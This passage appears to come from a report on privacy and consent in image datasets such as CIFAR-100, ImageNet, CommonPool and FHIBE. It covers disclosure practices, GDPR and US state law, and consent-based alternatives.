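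### A model disclosure for CIFAR-100

A useful disclosure can be short. The one below would fit above the download links on Krizhevsky's page. Most of it comes from published work, but the removal arrangements are a proposal.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton selected these pictures in 2009, mainly from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers had gathered them through seven search engines. The files do not name the photographers or the original web pages. |
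| Consent | There is no record that anyone asked the people pictured, the parents of the children or the photographers for permission. |
| People present | Five classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) hold 3,000 pictures, 1,800 of them in the three classes of children. A few are drawings. People may also appear by chance in other classes. The faces are visible, and some close-ups may be recognisable. |
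| Known offensive content | No known reports for CIFAR-100. Tiny Images had slurs among its category names. Whether any picture of a person here came from one of those categories is unknown. |
| Checks made | Paid workers chose the pictures, and the makers checked every label and removed the duplicates they found. Later researchers found duplicates in the training set for 891 test pictures. None of these checks concerned privacy. |
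| Removal | Write to the address below, which the university's computer science department maintains. Enclose the picture or its number. The department will reply within 30 days and remove the picture, with any duplicates, from the next version. It cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded. |
| Version history | Version 1 (2009), 60,000 pictures. Other researchers have released altered versions, including ciFAIR, which replaces the duplicates in the test set. |
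| Withdrawn sources | In 2020 MIT took Tiny Images offline permanently because of offensive labels and pictures, and asked researchers to stop using it. |

With this text, the student could answer both questions in a few lines. The consent entry is the weakest because only the three makers know whether it could be more definite. If they never asked anyone, "We did not ask" would be better than "There is no record". An auditor could also improve the entry on offensive content by using the index file on the page to check the original categories of the 3,000 pictures.

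Deleting one child's picture changes the file, so the removal entry commits the maintainers to numbering the versions and asking researchers to state which one they used. The maintainers may not want this commitment. The NeurIPS checklist already includes that instruction for authors. Removal also has a drawback for the child's family, because anyone who compares the old and new files can see which picture has gone. Maintainers could reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by removing pictures in batches.

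Other sites that distribute CIFAR-100 should display the same text, and Croissant could help. Most entries fit its existing fields, such as those for personal information and the maintenance plan, so a site could copy them automatically. Consent would need its own field to be searchable.

### Orphaned pages

One objection is that disclosures go out of date, because the people who write them change jobs, retire or lose interest. Krizhevsky's CIFAR-100 page is part of his personal site at the University of Toronto, and he does not say who would update it in his place. None of the 50 datasets that Rondina and colleagues took from OpenML and UCI had been updated since the start of 2021.

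This is a good reason to keep a disclosure short and to put an institution's address on it, but not to leave it out. Most of the model text describes events of 2009 and 2020, so only the removal address and the list of withdrawn sources need upkeep. A department or library can maintain an address for longer than a researcher can, and hosting sites can correct pages whose makers have moved on, as a Hugging Face employee did with parts of GLUE's card.

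Withdrawn sources are the harder problem, because the makers of a derived dataset may never learn that its source was withdrawn. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that withdrawn datasets often survive through unofficial copies and derivatives. Its example is MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces that supplied images for at least two later face datasets. According to Al Attrach and colleagues, Croissant 1.1 includes a way to link datasets to one another. If makers used it to name their sources, a site that learned of a withdrawal could put a notice on the page of every dataset made from the withdrawn one. The record so far suggests that many makers would not fill in these links unless the site required it.

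### Warnings that replace remedies

A warning can also let makers feel they have dealt with a problem that they have only mentioned. According to Hong and colleagues, the DataComp organisers wrote in the datasheet for CommonPool, their collection of 12.8 billion web images, that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". The organisers released it anyway, with automatic face blurring that missed faces in an estimated 100 million or more images. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times.

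Users can also ignore warnings. The organisers intended CommonPool for academic research and did not condone using it to train products, but they released the table of links under a licence that allows commercial use. The makers of LAION-5B, a similar collection of about 5 billion images, advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks. Developers of image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, trained on parts of it. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the responsibility lay with the website hosting the images.

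The warning in CommonPool's datasheet that sensitive data is "highly likely" is hard to act on because it doesn't give the amount or kind of data. Hong and colleagues later supplied figures for résumés, identity documents and missed faces by examining 0.1 per cent of the collection, and the organisers could have drawn a similar sample before release. A warning should include a count or an estimate, the steps the makers have taken, and the name of whoever handles complaints.

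Some findings should stop a release. Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read all the datasheet questions before collecting data so that they can spot such problems early, but they do not present datasheets as a complete solution to potential harms. A datasheet cannot force a maker to act on a bad answer, but it records that the maker knew about the problem. Reviewers and critics can then ask why the release went ahead, which is harder if the web page doesn't mention the problem.

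### Disclosure as a guide for misuse

A detailed disclosure might help someone misuse the data. CommonPool's table of face positions, for example, is as useful for collecting faces as for blurring them. LAION's makers offered a search tool that let people look for their own pictures, but a stalker could use it to look for someone else's.

In both cases the danger comes from information about where to find particular people, which a disclosure does not need. Makers can state what kinds of personal information a dataset holds, roughly how much there is and how they looked for it, without listing file names. Prabhu and Birhane did much the same, publishing the number and categories of the revealing pictures in ImageNet, but no names. Even a category can narrow a search, so makers who find something serious should delete it before they describe it.

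For CIFAR-100, the model disclosure would give a malicious reader almost nothing new. The files already label 600 pictures "girl", and Krizhevsky's page links to the index of their positions in Tiny Images.

Dataset makers could also restrict the data itself to approved users, but NeurIPS accepts controlled access for new datasets only where the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records, and only if a large section of the public can apply.

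### The cost of candour

Disclosure takes little time compared with making a dataset. Al Attrach and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 30 minutes to write a Croissant file by hand. However, Arda and colleagues report that 16 per cent of authors who answered a survey after NeurIPS 2025 had difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and producing the Croissant file.

Automation can do only part of this work. When Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that fill in Croissant fields from a dataset's paper, the best scored 0.71 out of 1. Newer models will probably do better, but no model can extract an account of consent that the dataset's makers never wrote. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because answering the questions is meant to make people reconsider what they are doing.

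Legal risk is a more serious deterrent, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose the organisation behind a dataset to it. A maker who writes "We did not ask" gives a complainant more evidence than one who also did not ask but wrote nothing. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the most careful makers bear most of this risk. Conferences and hosting sites could spread the risk more evenly by requiring everyone to answer the same questions, including researchers who reuse old datasets, as NeurIPS did in 2021.

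## Whether the law requires consent or disclosure

Dataset makers can often lawfully collect photographs of people from the web without asking them, because no general law in the European Union or the United States requires consent. EU law does require some legal justification, and usually at least a public notice. In the United States, the requirements depend on the state, the kind of data and the kind of organisation. Newer laws on training data require disclosure from developers of AI models, but not from people who maintain datasets.

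### The legal grounds in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, public or not, including collecting, storing and publishing it. The "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, needs one of six legal grounds: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the controller's "legitimate interests". The six have equal standing, so a controller with another valid ground doesn't need consent.

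Public interest and legitimate interests are the only realistic legal grounds for using photographs of strangers. Public universities generally rely on public interest, because public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks. Private organisations usually rely on legitimate interests.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The board concludes that consent will rarely work, because an organisation that scrapes the web has no contact with the people concerned and usually can't identify them. It also concludes that publishing something on an open page, such as a photograph, does not amount to consent to scraping, even if the site has no robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay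 away.

The EDPB's draft covers only private organisations that collect data for generative AI, so it could apply to a set of labelled photographs only by analogy. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the text may still change.

The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, and to others if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so American universities can fall outside it. But a laboratory in Lyon that copies ImageNet onto its own server is handling personal data in France and needs its own legal basis. The EDPB treats the organisation that scraped a dataset and the one that later trains on it as separately responsible, unless they planned the work together.

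### Legitimate interests and a scraped set of photographs

If a private research institute in Germany wants a million web photographs to train a program that recognises household objects, it must meet three conditions to rely on legitimate interests.

The first requirement is a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. This is easy to meet, since the European Data Protection Board has already accepted aims such as building a chat assistant or detecting fraud.

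The second is necessity, which requires the institute to ask whether an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. Accuracy tests on ImageNet are relevant evidence, because blurring faces reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The institute would therefore struggle to show that it needs clear faces to classify objects. It could reply that even a small loss means blurring is not equally effective, and this argument would have some merit for categories such as harmonicas and masks, where the loss is larger. Blurring also cannot remove the need for a legal ground, because the institute has to download a photograph before it can blur it.

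The third condition requires weighing the institute's interest against the interests and rights of the people pictured. The EDPB considers how private the data is, whether it shows children, how many people it covers, and what those people could reasonably expect. Its examples show that these expectations matter a lot.

| EDPB example | Likely result |
|---|---|
| People post on an open site that allows scraping and informs them of it | They can reasonably expect others to use the data to develop AI |
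| People post on a site that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training | They can't reasonably expect it |
| A company gathers public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, with no safeguards | It can't rely on legitimate interests |
| A developer trains a text model only on openly available material that people clearly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and publishes its sources | The balance is generally in the developer's favour |

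The wedding photograph from 2007 fits none of these well. A studio assistant posted it, so the couple did not make it public, and nobody then could have expected AI training on this scale. But a program that recognises kettles has no effect on the couple unless somebody identifies them. The institute could improve its position by excluding pages behind a login, letting people object before collection starts, and deleting personal data it doesn't need. The EDPB counts such steps in the institute's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

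In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, accepting Meta's legitimate interests as a legal ground. The court was ruling on an urgent application, which is quicker and less thorough than a full trial. Meta had also told its users about the plan and given them a way to object, which the makers of a scraped dataset can rarely do.

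### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of some kinds of data unless an exception applies. It covers information that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using any of these. A photograph counts as biometric data only when it undergoes technical processing that can identify a person, but it can be sensitive for other reasons. For example, a picture of two grooms reveals their sexual orientation.

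One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It might cover a wedding picture that the groom posted, but not one that his photographer posted. Explicit consent is another exception, though it is as impractical here as ordinary consent.

A curator may not know that a collection contains such pictures until after downloading it. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means acting when a person asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can apply to people who accidentally collect sensitive data while scraping the web for AI. They must filter the sources beforehand, delete sensitive items as soon as they find them, and prevent their spread.

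That last condition is a serious obstacle for a public dataset, which exists to be shared. A company can keep its training data on its own servers and filter its model's output, but a university that offers a dataset for download can't control the copies. privacyworld.blog's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) criticizes the EDPB more broadly for admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but not always adjusting its requirements to match.

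### The duty to inform people

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. It must say who it is, where the data came from, why it is using the data and what rights the person has. The article makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. According to the EDPB, a controller judging whether the effort is disproportionate should consider the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

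In one EDPB example, a developer who collects 20 years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers does not have to notify each person individually. In another, a developer who collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must notify them individually. ImageNet resembles the first case, and the traceable résumés in CommonPool resemble the second, because most résumés include contact details.

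Even when the exception applies, the controller must publish the information. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the web addresses and the dates of collection. The GDPR therefore requires controllers to provide some of the documentation that Gebru and colleagues proposed as voluntary. A European maintainer of a dataset like CIFAR-100 could state the source and purpose, but couldn't list the original pages because the files don't record them.

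The GDPR does not require a controller to identify people just to carry out its duties towards them. A maintainer would not have to work out who the 600 girls in CIFAR-100 are, but a mother who supplied her daughter's picture and its number in the dataset could ask for the picture to be deleted.

### Exceptions for research

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer, and they can more easily rely on the exception to the duty to notify each person. They may also use sensitive data if EU or national law allows it and sets safeguards. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), the EDPB published draft guidelines in April 2026 that cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, including projects that use AI and large datasets.

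As a condition of these exceptions, Article 89 requires researchers to use data that doesn't identify anyone if such data would serve their purpose. Hiding faces does little harm to most object recognition, so leaving them visible is hard to justify in that work. Researchers who study facial expressions would have a much better reason to leave them visible.

The exceptions also depend on how the data is used. A university can limit its own use to research, but anyone can download a public dataset for other purposes. Hong and colleagues doubt that a company training a commercial product could claim the research exception for sensitive data, and they stress that academics who claim it must still provide safeguards.

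### When a blurred image is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so blurring that made an image anonymous would remove every duty described above. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft from July, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if the chance of anyone identifying that person is insignificant in practice. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name.

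The EDPB proposes three tests for whether data is anonymous: whether it contains a unique combination of details about one person, whether someone could match it with other data about that person, and whether someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about them. The data is anonymous if the answer to all three is no. If any answer is yes, the data needs further analysis, because a unique record doesn't always lead to a person.

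The answer can differ from one holder of the data to another. The maker of a public dataset has to consider everyone who might download it, including neighbours, journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people. A contractual promise is weaker than a legal prohibition, so ImageNet's terms of access would carry limited weight.

| Picture with the face blurred | Probably anonymous? |
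|---|---|
| A distant passer-by in plain clothes, with no clear copy available | Yes |
| The bridegroom, whose studio album is still online | No, because the suit and church link the two pictures |
| An incidental person in ImageNet-1K | Usually not, because the unblurred version is also available |
| A person with a blurred face and a caption giving their name | No |

The third row applies to most ImageNet images with faces. The ImageNet team could make matching harder by withdrawing the originals, but many copies would remain.

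Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. A dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data falls under the GDPR unless its holder separates the two. ImageNet's human checkers missed some faces, so the blurred ImageNet-1K almost certainly still contains personal data.

Blurring still helps a controller pass the balancing test because it reduces the effect on the people pictured. It helps most when the controller also deletes the originals. Hong and colleagues argue, however, that a regulator could use incomplete blurring as proof that the dataset's makers knew of the risk and did too little about it.

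### CommonPool under European and American law

Hong and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, applied the GDPR and the privacy laws of California and Oregon to CommonPool. These laws regulate organisations rather than files, so the group's answer depends on who holds the data.

| Holder | GDPR | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| American university team that compiled it | Possibly, if scraping counts as monitoring people in the EU | No, the law covers for-profit businesses | Possibly for non-profit bodies since July 2025, if they handle enough Oregonians' data |
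| Large American company that trains a model on it | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Yes, if it does business there | Yes, if it handles enough Oregonians' data |
| Laboratory in the EU | Yes | No | No |

California's law applies to a business that has annual revenue above $25 million (since raised for inflation), that buys, sells or shares the data of 100,000 Californian consumers or households, or that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Oregon's law has no revenue threshold and applies to organisations that handle the personal data of 100,000 residents in a year, or 25,000 if they earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data. Hong and colleagues think CommonPool alone could easily contain 100,000 Oregonians, though they did not measure this. ImageNet-1K could not realistically contain that many, since it has only 562,626 marked faces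 from the whole world.

Where the GDPR applies, Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer would pass the legitimate-interests test. The people in the images had no reason to expect this use, and the developer would struggle to show that it needs 136,000 résumés to train a general image model. The researchers also point to duties that a holder of the dataset could not fulfil, such as finding one person's data among billions of images on request, or warning people it can't contact if the collection were stolen.

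The analysis is persuasive on necessity and the practical duties, but it overstates some points. Hong and colleagues count children's data among the GDPR's special categories, although Article 9 does not mention it. The GDPR gives children extra protection elsewhere, including in the balancing test. Hong and colleagues also describe every face image as biometric data, which is too broad. Their comparison with Clearview AI fits a company that builds face recognition better than a team that compiles pictures for general training.

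### "Publicly available" information in California and Oregon

American state privacy laws differ most from the GDPR in how they treat public information. California and Oregon exclude it from their definitions of personal information. The exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media, and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public.

In California, the exemption does not cover information that someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Oregon requires consent for sensitive data, which includes all personal data of a known child under 13. For a child's data, a parent must consent.

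Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool as a whole can't qualify for the exemption. Its makers collected images automatically and never considered who had posted each one or for what audience, so they had no "reasonable basis" for believing that the people pictured had made them public. This argument is strong for a résumé on an obscure page but weaker for a news photograph, and they accept that a business could claim the exemption for some of the data. Their reading rests on the wording of the laws, which a court might interpret more generously.

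Californian law probably favours the company in the wedding example. The exemption also covers information that a person disclosed to someone without restricting the audience, if the recipient then made it public. This may apply to a couple who hired the photographer and set no conditions. The aunt may not have noticed the camera, so she has a better argument that she disclosed nothing.

### Consent for biometric data in Illinois

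The strictest American rule is in Illinois, where the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry, fingerprints or similar data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Act excludes photographs, but courts have held that it covers face scans made from them.

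In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million photographs of faces that had been posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, along with measurements of the faces. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose photographs were included, sued Microsoft and Amazon under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act for obtaining the dataset without consent. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies before trial. The Act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the companies' staff had downloaded and reviewed the dataset elsewhere. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the companies should have had consent.

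Makers of general image datasets have less legal risk under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act than IBM did. A face box like those published for ImageNet records a face's location but not its shape, so it probably isn't a scan of face geometry. The Act also doesn't cover many universities. It exempts government bodies and financial institutions, and in *Duerr v. Bradley University* (2022) a federal court dismissed a claim against a private university because its student lending made it a financial institution.

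### Research freedom and public availability

Opponents of stricter rules argue that research is a protected freedom. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression, and the US Constitution strongly protects the publication of truthful information. California's law separately exempts lawfully obtained, truthful information on matters of public concern. Opponents also argue that people who post openly waive their privacy, but that argument fails when someone else posted the picture.

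Their most practical argument is that a strict consent rule would hurt university teams, which have no customers to ask, more than a company like Meta, which has billions of users and can change its terms. Outsiders can also inspect public datasets, but not most companies' training data. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because its makers had published it.

Freedom of research is a stronger justification for doing research than for distributing data without limits, since a university can share data with other researchers without offering it to everyone. Requiring consent in every case would probably harm university teams, which is a good reason for the law to allow other legal grounds, as the GDPR does. That harm is a weaker justification for a release like CommonPool, whose makers could have removed many of the identity documents and résumés first.

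### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon make the legal ground for AI training more explicit. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a package of amendments, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of data and privacy rules. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Many developers already rely on this ground, but its use is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

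The agreement is only a negotiating position, although the privacy group noyb described the change as already passed. In its *AI* (2026), noyb attacked the agreement as "digital expropriation". Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), its political groups were still far apart in October. The existing GDPR rules therefore still apply in December 2026. The new article would clearly help companies that train models, but its wording refers to developing and operating AI, so it is less clear whether it would help a university that only publishes a dataset.

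### Laws that require disclosure of training data

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires documentation of the data used to train generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content.

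| | EU AI Act, public summary | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for models already on the market | January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, including open ones | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, free or paid, if released or substantially changed since January 2022 |
| What they disclose about sources | Large public datasets by name, the main websites scraped, and whether they used data from their own users | Sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, and when the developer collected it |
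| What they disclose about personal information | No separate entry for consent or for the number of people in the data | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Maintainer of an academic benchmark | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither law covers the maintainers of ImageNet, CIFAR-100 or GLUE, because a dataset is not a model. Someone who trains an ordinary image classifier on ImageNet is not covered either. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, images or video. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, about 1/30,000 of that threshold. A university that releases a free chatbot to the public could fall under AB 2013, since the law also applies to free systems.

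People whose data is in a small benchmark will learn little from the European summaries, because the Commission's template requires a developer to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type used for the model. If a model were trained on a collection the size of CommonPool, ImageNet-1K would make up about 0.01 per cent of that data.

AB 2013 appears more useful because it has a specific entry for personal information, but it uses the definition in California's privacy law, which excludes "publicly available" information. A developer who believes scraped photographs fall under that exclusion could therefore report that its data includes no personal information, even if it includes millions of faces.

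xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

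## Datasets built with consent, without people, or with opt-outs

The GDPR's duties apply to anyone who holds pictures of identifiable people, so a dataset maker can avoid most of those duties by leaving such pictures out. A maker who needs pictures of people can ask for their consent first and pay them. Using whatever is online and removing a picture when somebody objects is much cheaper.

### PASS, a collection of photographs without people

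Many researchers use ImageNet only for pretraining. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) asked whether pretraining needs pictures of people at all. They built a collection of about 1.4 million photographs for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. One such method, MoCo, trains a network to match two differently cropped and coloured copies of the same photograph. Because the researchers needed no labels, they could avoid using search engines and a list of categories, both of which had caused problems in ImageNet.

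| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Start with YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs that records each one's creator and licence | About 100 million |
| Keep those under a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit | 17 million |
| Remove broken files and pictures of a single colour | 10 million |
| Remove pictures in which detection software finds a face or a person | 6 million |
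| Take at most 80 pictures per photographer, draw a random sample, have people check it, and remove duplicates | 1,440,191 |

The face detector rejected a picture if any part of it scored even 0.02 out of 1, so it probably discarded many harmless pictures. Paid annotators then spent three weeks looking for what the software had missed, including parts of bodies, names, signatures and licence plates. They flagged about 2 per cent of the pictures, mostly because of licence plates. When the researchers checked 2,000 of the annotators' decisions, they found two minor misses. At that rate, about 1,400 pictures in the final collection would still contain something the annotators should have caught, though an estimate based on two errors is very rough.

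The next table compares networks pretrained with MoCo on ImageNet-1K, on ImageNet-1K after software had removed the pictures with people, and on PASS. For the first four tests, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of the pretrained network and measured top-1 accuracy. For the last three, they trained the whole network further and measured average precision. All scores are in per cent.

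| Test | ImageNet | ImageNet without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own categories | 67.5 | 65.6 | 59.5 |
| Scenes (Places205) | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Dried plants (Herbarium 2019) | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10) | 91.6 | 90.7 | 81.0 |
| Finding objects (COCO) | 38.7 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Finding people (COCO) | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Matching pixels to places on the body (COCO) | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

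Removing the people from ImageNet made little difference to these networks. The larger gaps between ImageNet and PASS come mainly from which pictures each contains. For example, ImageNet includes all of CIFAR-10's categories, which gives it an advantage on the CIFAR-10 test. Asano and colleagues also tried a version of PASS with people left in, and most scores changed by less than two points.

Networks pretrained on PASS, which contains almost no people, were as good at finding people as networks pretrained on ImageNet. They learned about people in later training on COCO, whose web photographs show many people. PASS therefore reduces the number of people whose pictures a developer uses, but training a model to recognise people still requires some pictures of them.

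Leaving people out lowers accuracy much more when a network learns from labels. A network trained this way on ImageNet without people scored 69.1 per cent on ImageNet's test, compared with 76.3 for one trained on all the pictures. On scenes, the score fell from 51.5 to 40.0. Blurring the faces lowers the ImageNet score by less than one point. Part of the larger drop probably comes from having fewer pictures to learn from, especially in categories such as bridegroom, where nearly every picture shows a face.

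PASS has no labels, so it can't replace ImageNet as a benchmark. Its pictures come mostly from the United States, Europe and Japan, where Flickr has most of its users. It still contains some personal information. The licence requires credit, so the accompanying table gives photographers' usernames. The table also gives the dates of their pictures, and about 552,000 pictures have a recorded location. The photographers chose a licence that permits reuse, but nobody asked them about this use.

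### Paying people to appear in a dataset

Some tests need images of people, such as checking whether a face detector works equally well on light and dark skin. Meta paid people to record short videos for this purpose. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first collection, Casual Conversations, and *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor. Sony AI did the same with photographs for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). It published the research in *Nature* in 2025, according to AIhub's interview with the project's leader, *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025).

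| | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Where | Five American cities | Seven countries | Worldwide |
| What participants agreed to | Use of their likeness to improve AI | Use of their data to assess the fairness of AI | Public release, mainly for testing models for bias |
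| Use for training models | Not with the labels supplied | Allowed, but not with labels such as age, gender or disability | Forbidden, except for tools that detect or reduce bias |

Participants in all three gave their own age and other details, so nobody had to guess them from a face. In Popular Science's *Meta attempts a new, more 'inclusive' AI training dataset*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, called the second Meta collection "a solid step" and singled out the participants' consent and pay.

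Permission to use someone's likeness "for improving AI" is very broad. A contest for software that detects deepfakes (convincingly faked videos) took almost half of its hidden test set from the first Casual Conversations collection, and its organisers altered some of the videos to make the fakes. Participants who imagined a fairness test might not have expected that. In April 2021 Meta limited the collection to testing, but by November *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) was offering transcripts of the same videos for training new models. Both uses may fall within what participants signed, which is a problem with such general consent.

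Sony's consent form was more specific. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that participants learned beforehand that Sony would publish their pictures and personal details but not their names. Recruiters also had to warn them that strangers might misuse the pictures for deepfakes or false online identities. Sony's terms forbid users from identifying anyone, guessing a person's race or religion, or testing tools for emotion recognition or law enforcement.

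Sony also hid bystanders' whole bodies, not just their faces. One or two people in each picture had signed the form, and annotators outlined anyone else who was visible. Sony removed licence plates, street numbers, lit phone screens, signatures and similar details too, using a list of 42 kinds of private information that appears to be the one Orekondy and colleagues compiled. The ImageNet team had thought it might not yet be feasible to hide all 42 kinds in its pictures. Sony could take more care because it had fewer than 11,000 pictures to check, compared with ImageNet's 1.4 million.

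Consent also needs checking, because a participant could submit a stranger's photograph. Sony searched the web for copies of the submitted pictures and left out any picture for which it could not confirm consent. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that the search is not fully accurate.

### The price of asking

FHIBE took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Collecting the pictures cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved.

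Replacing the 243,198 pictures in ImageNet-1K that show faces would cost about $7 million at $30 a picture, which is a lot for a university but little for a large AI company. Replacing all of CommonPool at that price would cost $384 billion. These figures are rough because a bulk buyer might pay less per picture, and Sony paid for an unusually varied group of people. Consent still seems affordable for benchmarks and datasets of ImageNet's size, but not for collections of billions of pictures.

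### Whether paid consent is free

Several features of FHIBE suggest that people joined freely. All participants were adults who signed a form, knew the pay before they started and could stop at any time. They could answer "prefer not to say" to several sensitive questions, and anyone who withdraws later keeps the money. An outside ethics board approved the project as posing no more than minimal risk.

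The pay is harder to defend. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), a companion document on working conditions, Sony's contractors had to pay workers at least their country's minimum wage for each hour of work. Where a country had no minimum, the contractor proposed a rate for Sony to approve. The wage covered participants' time, but Sony may keep their pictures for up to 20 years. Higher pay would be fairer, but it would also make the offer harder for a poor person to refuse.

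Sony aimed for an even spread of ages and ancestries but ended up with more young people and more people of African and Asian ancestry than planned. The imbalance may only reflect where the contractors had workers. It also fits Prabhu and Birhane's suggestion that the people who pose for such datasets might mostly be poor.

Participants may also not have understood what they were consenting to. All the materials were in English, and contractors tested participants with three multiple-choice questions. Participants had to answer two correctly and got a second attempt if they failed. Someone could pass that test and still not understand a form about transferring biometric data to the United States. Hutiri and Hoag compare the risk with that of posting pictures on social media, but FHIBE links each face to an age, nationality, ancestry and skin tone, which a social media post usually doesn't.

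People's consent to an ordinary job counts even if they took it because they needed the money. The same is true of FHIBE's participants, who had far more say than anyone in ImageNet. The main difference is that the consequences of being in a dataset can outlast the work, so the value of consent depends heavily on whether people can withdraw it.

Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China from its consent-based dataset. The datasheet gives no reason for the American exclusions, but Illinois law requires consent for face scans and lets people sue over them, which probably explains at least that one.

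### Whether withdrawal reaches copies and trained models

A FHIBE participant can write to Sony at any time and ask it to delete some or all of their data. Sony checks the person's identity, aims to act within 30 days, and releases a new version without the pictures. It then emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it, as they agreed to do when they accepted the terms. Sony can contact them because users must register with a name, organisation, email address and purpose.

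ImageNet's terms have no clause of this kind, and Luccioni and Crawford found developers still pretraining on its 2011 release after the team had replaced it. Sony's arrangement is much better, but it relies on users to keep their word. Sony does not monitor what they do with the files, and a user who has shared them against the terms is unlikely to admit it.

Withdrawing data does not change models already trained on it. Participants agreed that withdrawal would not affect software or publications that others had already derived from their data. This matters little for FHIBE, because the terms forbid almost all training, and a model does not learn a picture by being tested on it. It matters more for Casual Conversations v2, which developers may use for some training. Participants can withdraw at any time, and Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) gives an email address for requests,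 but the page does not mention copies that others already have.

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not stop an image generator that has memorised it from reproducing it. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered more than a thousand training pictures from image generators, some by entering the original captions.

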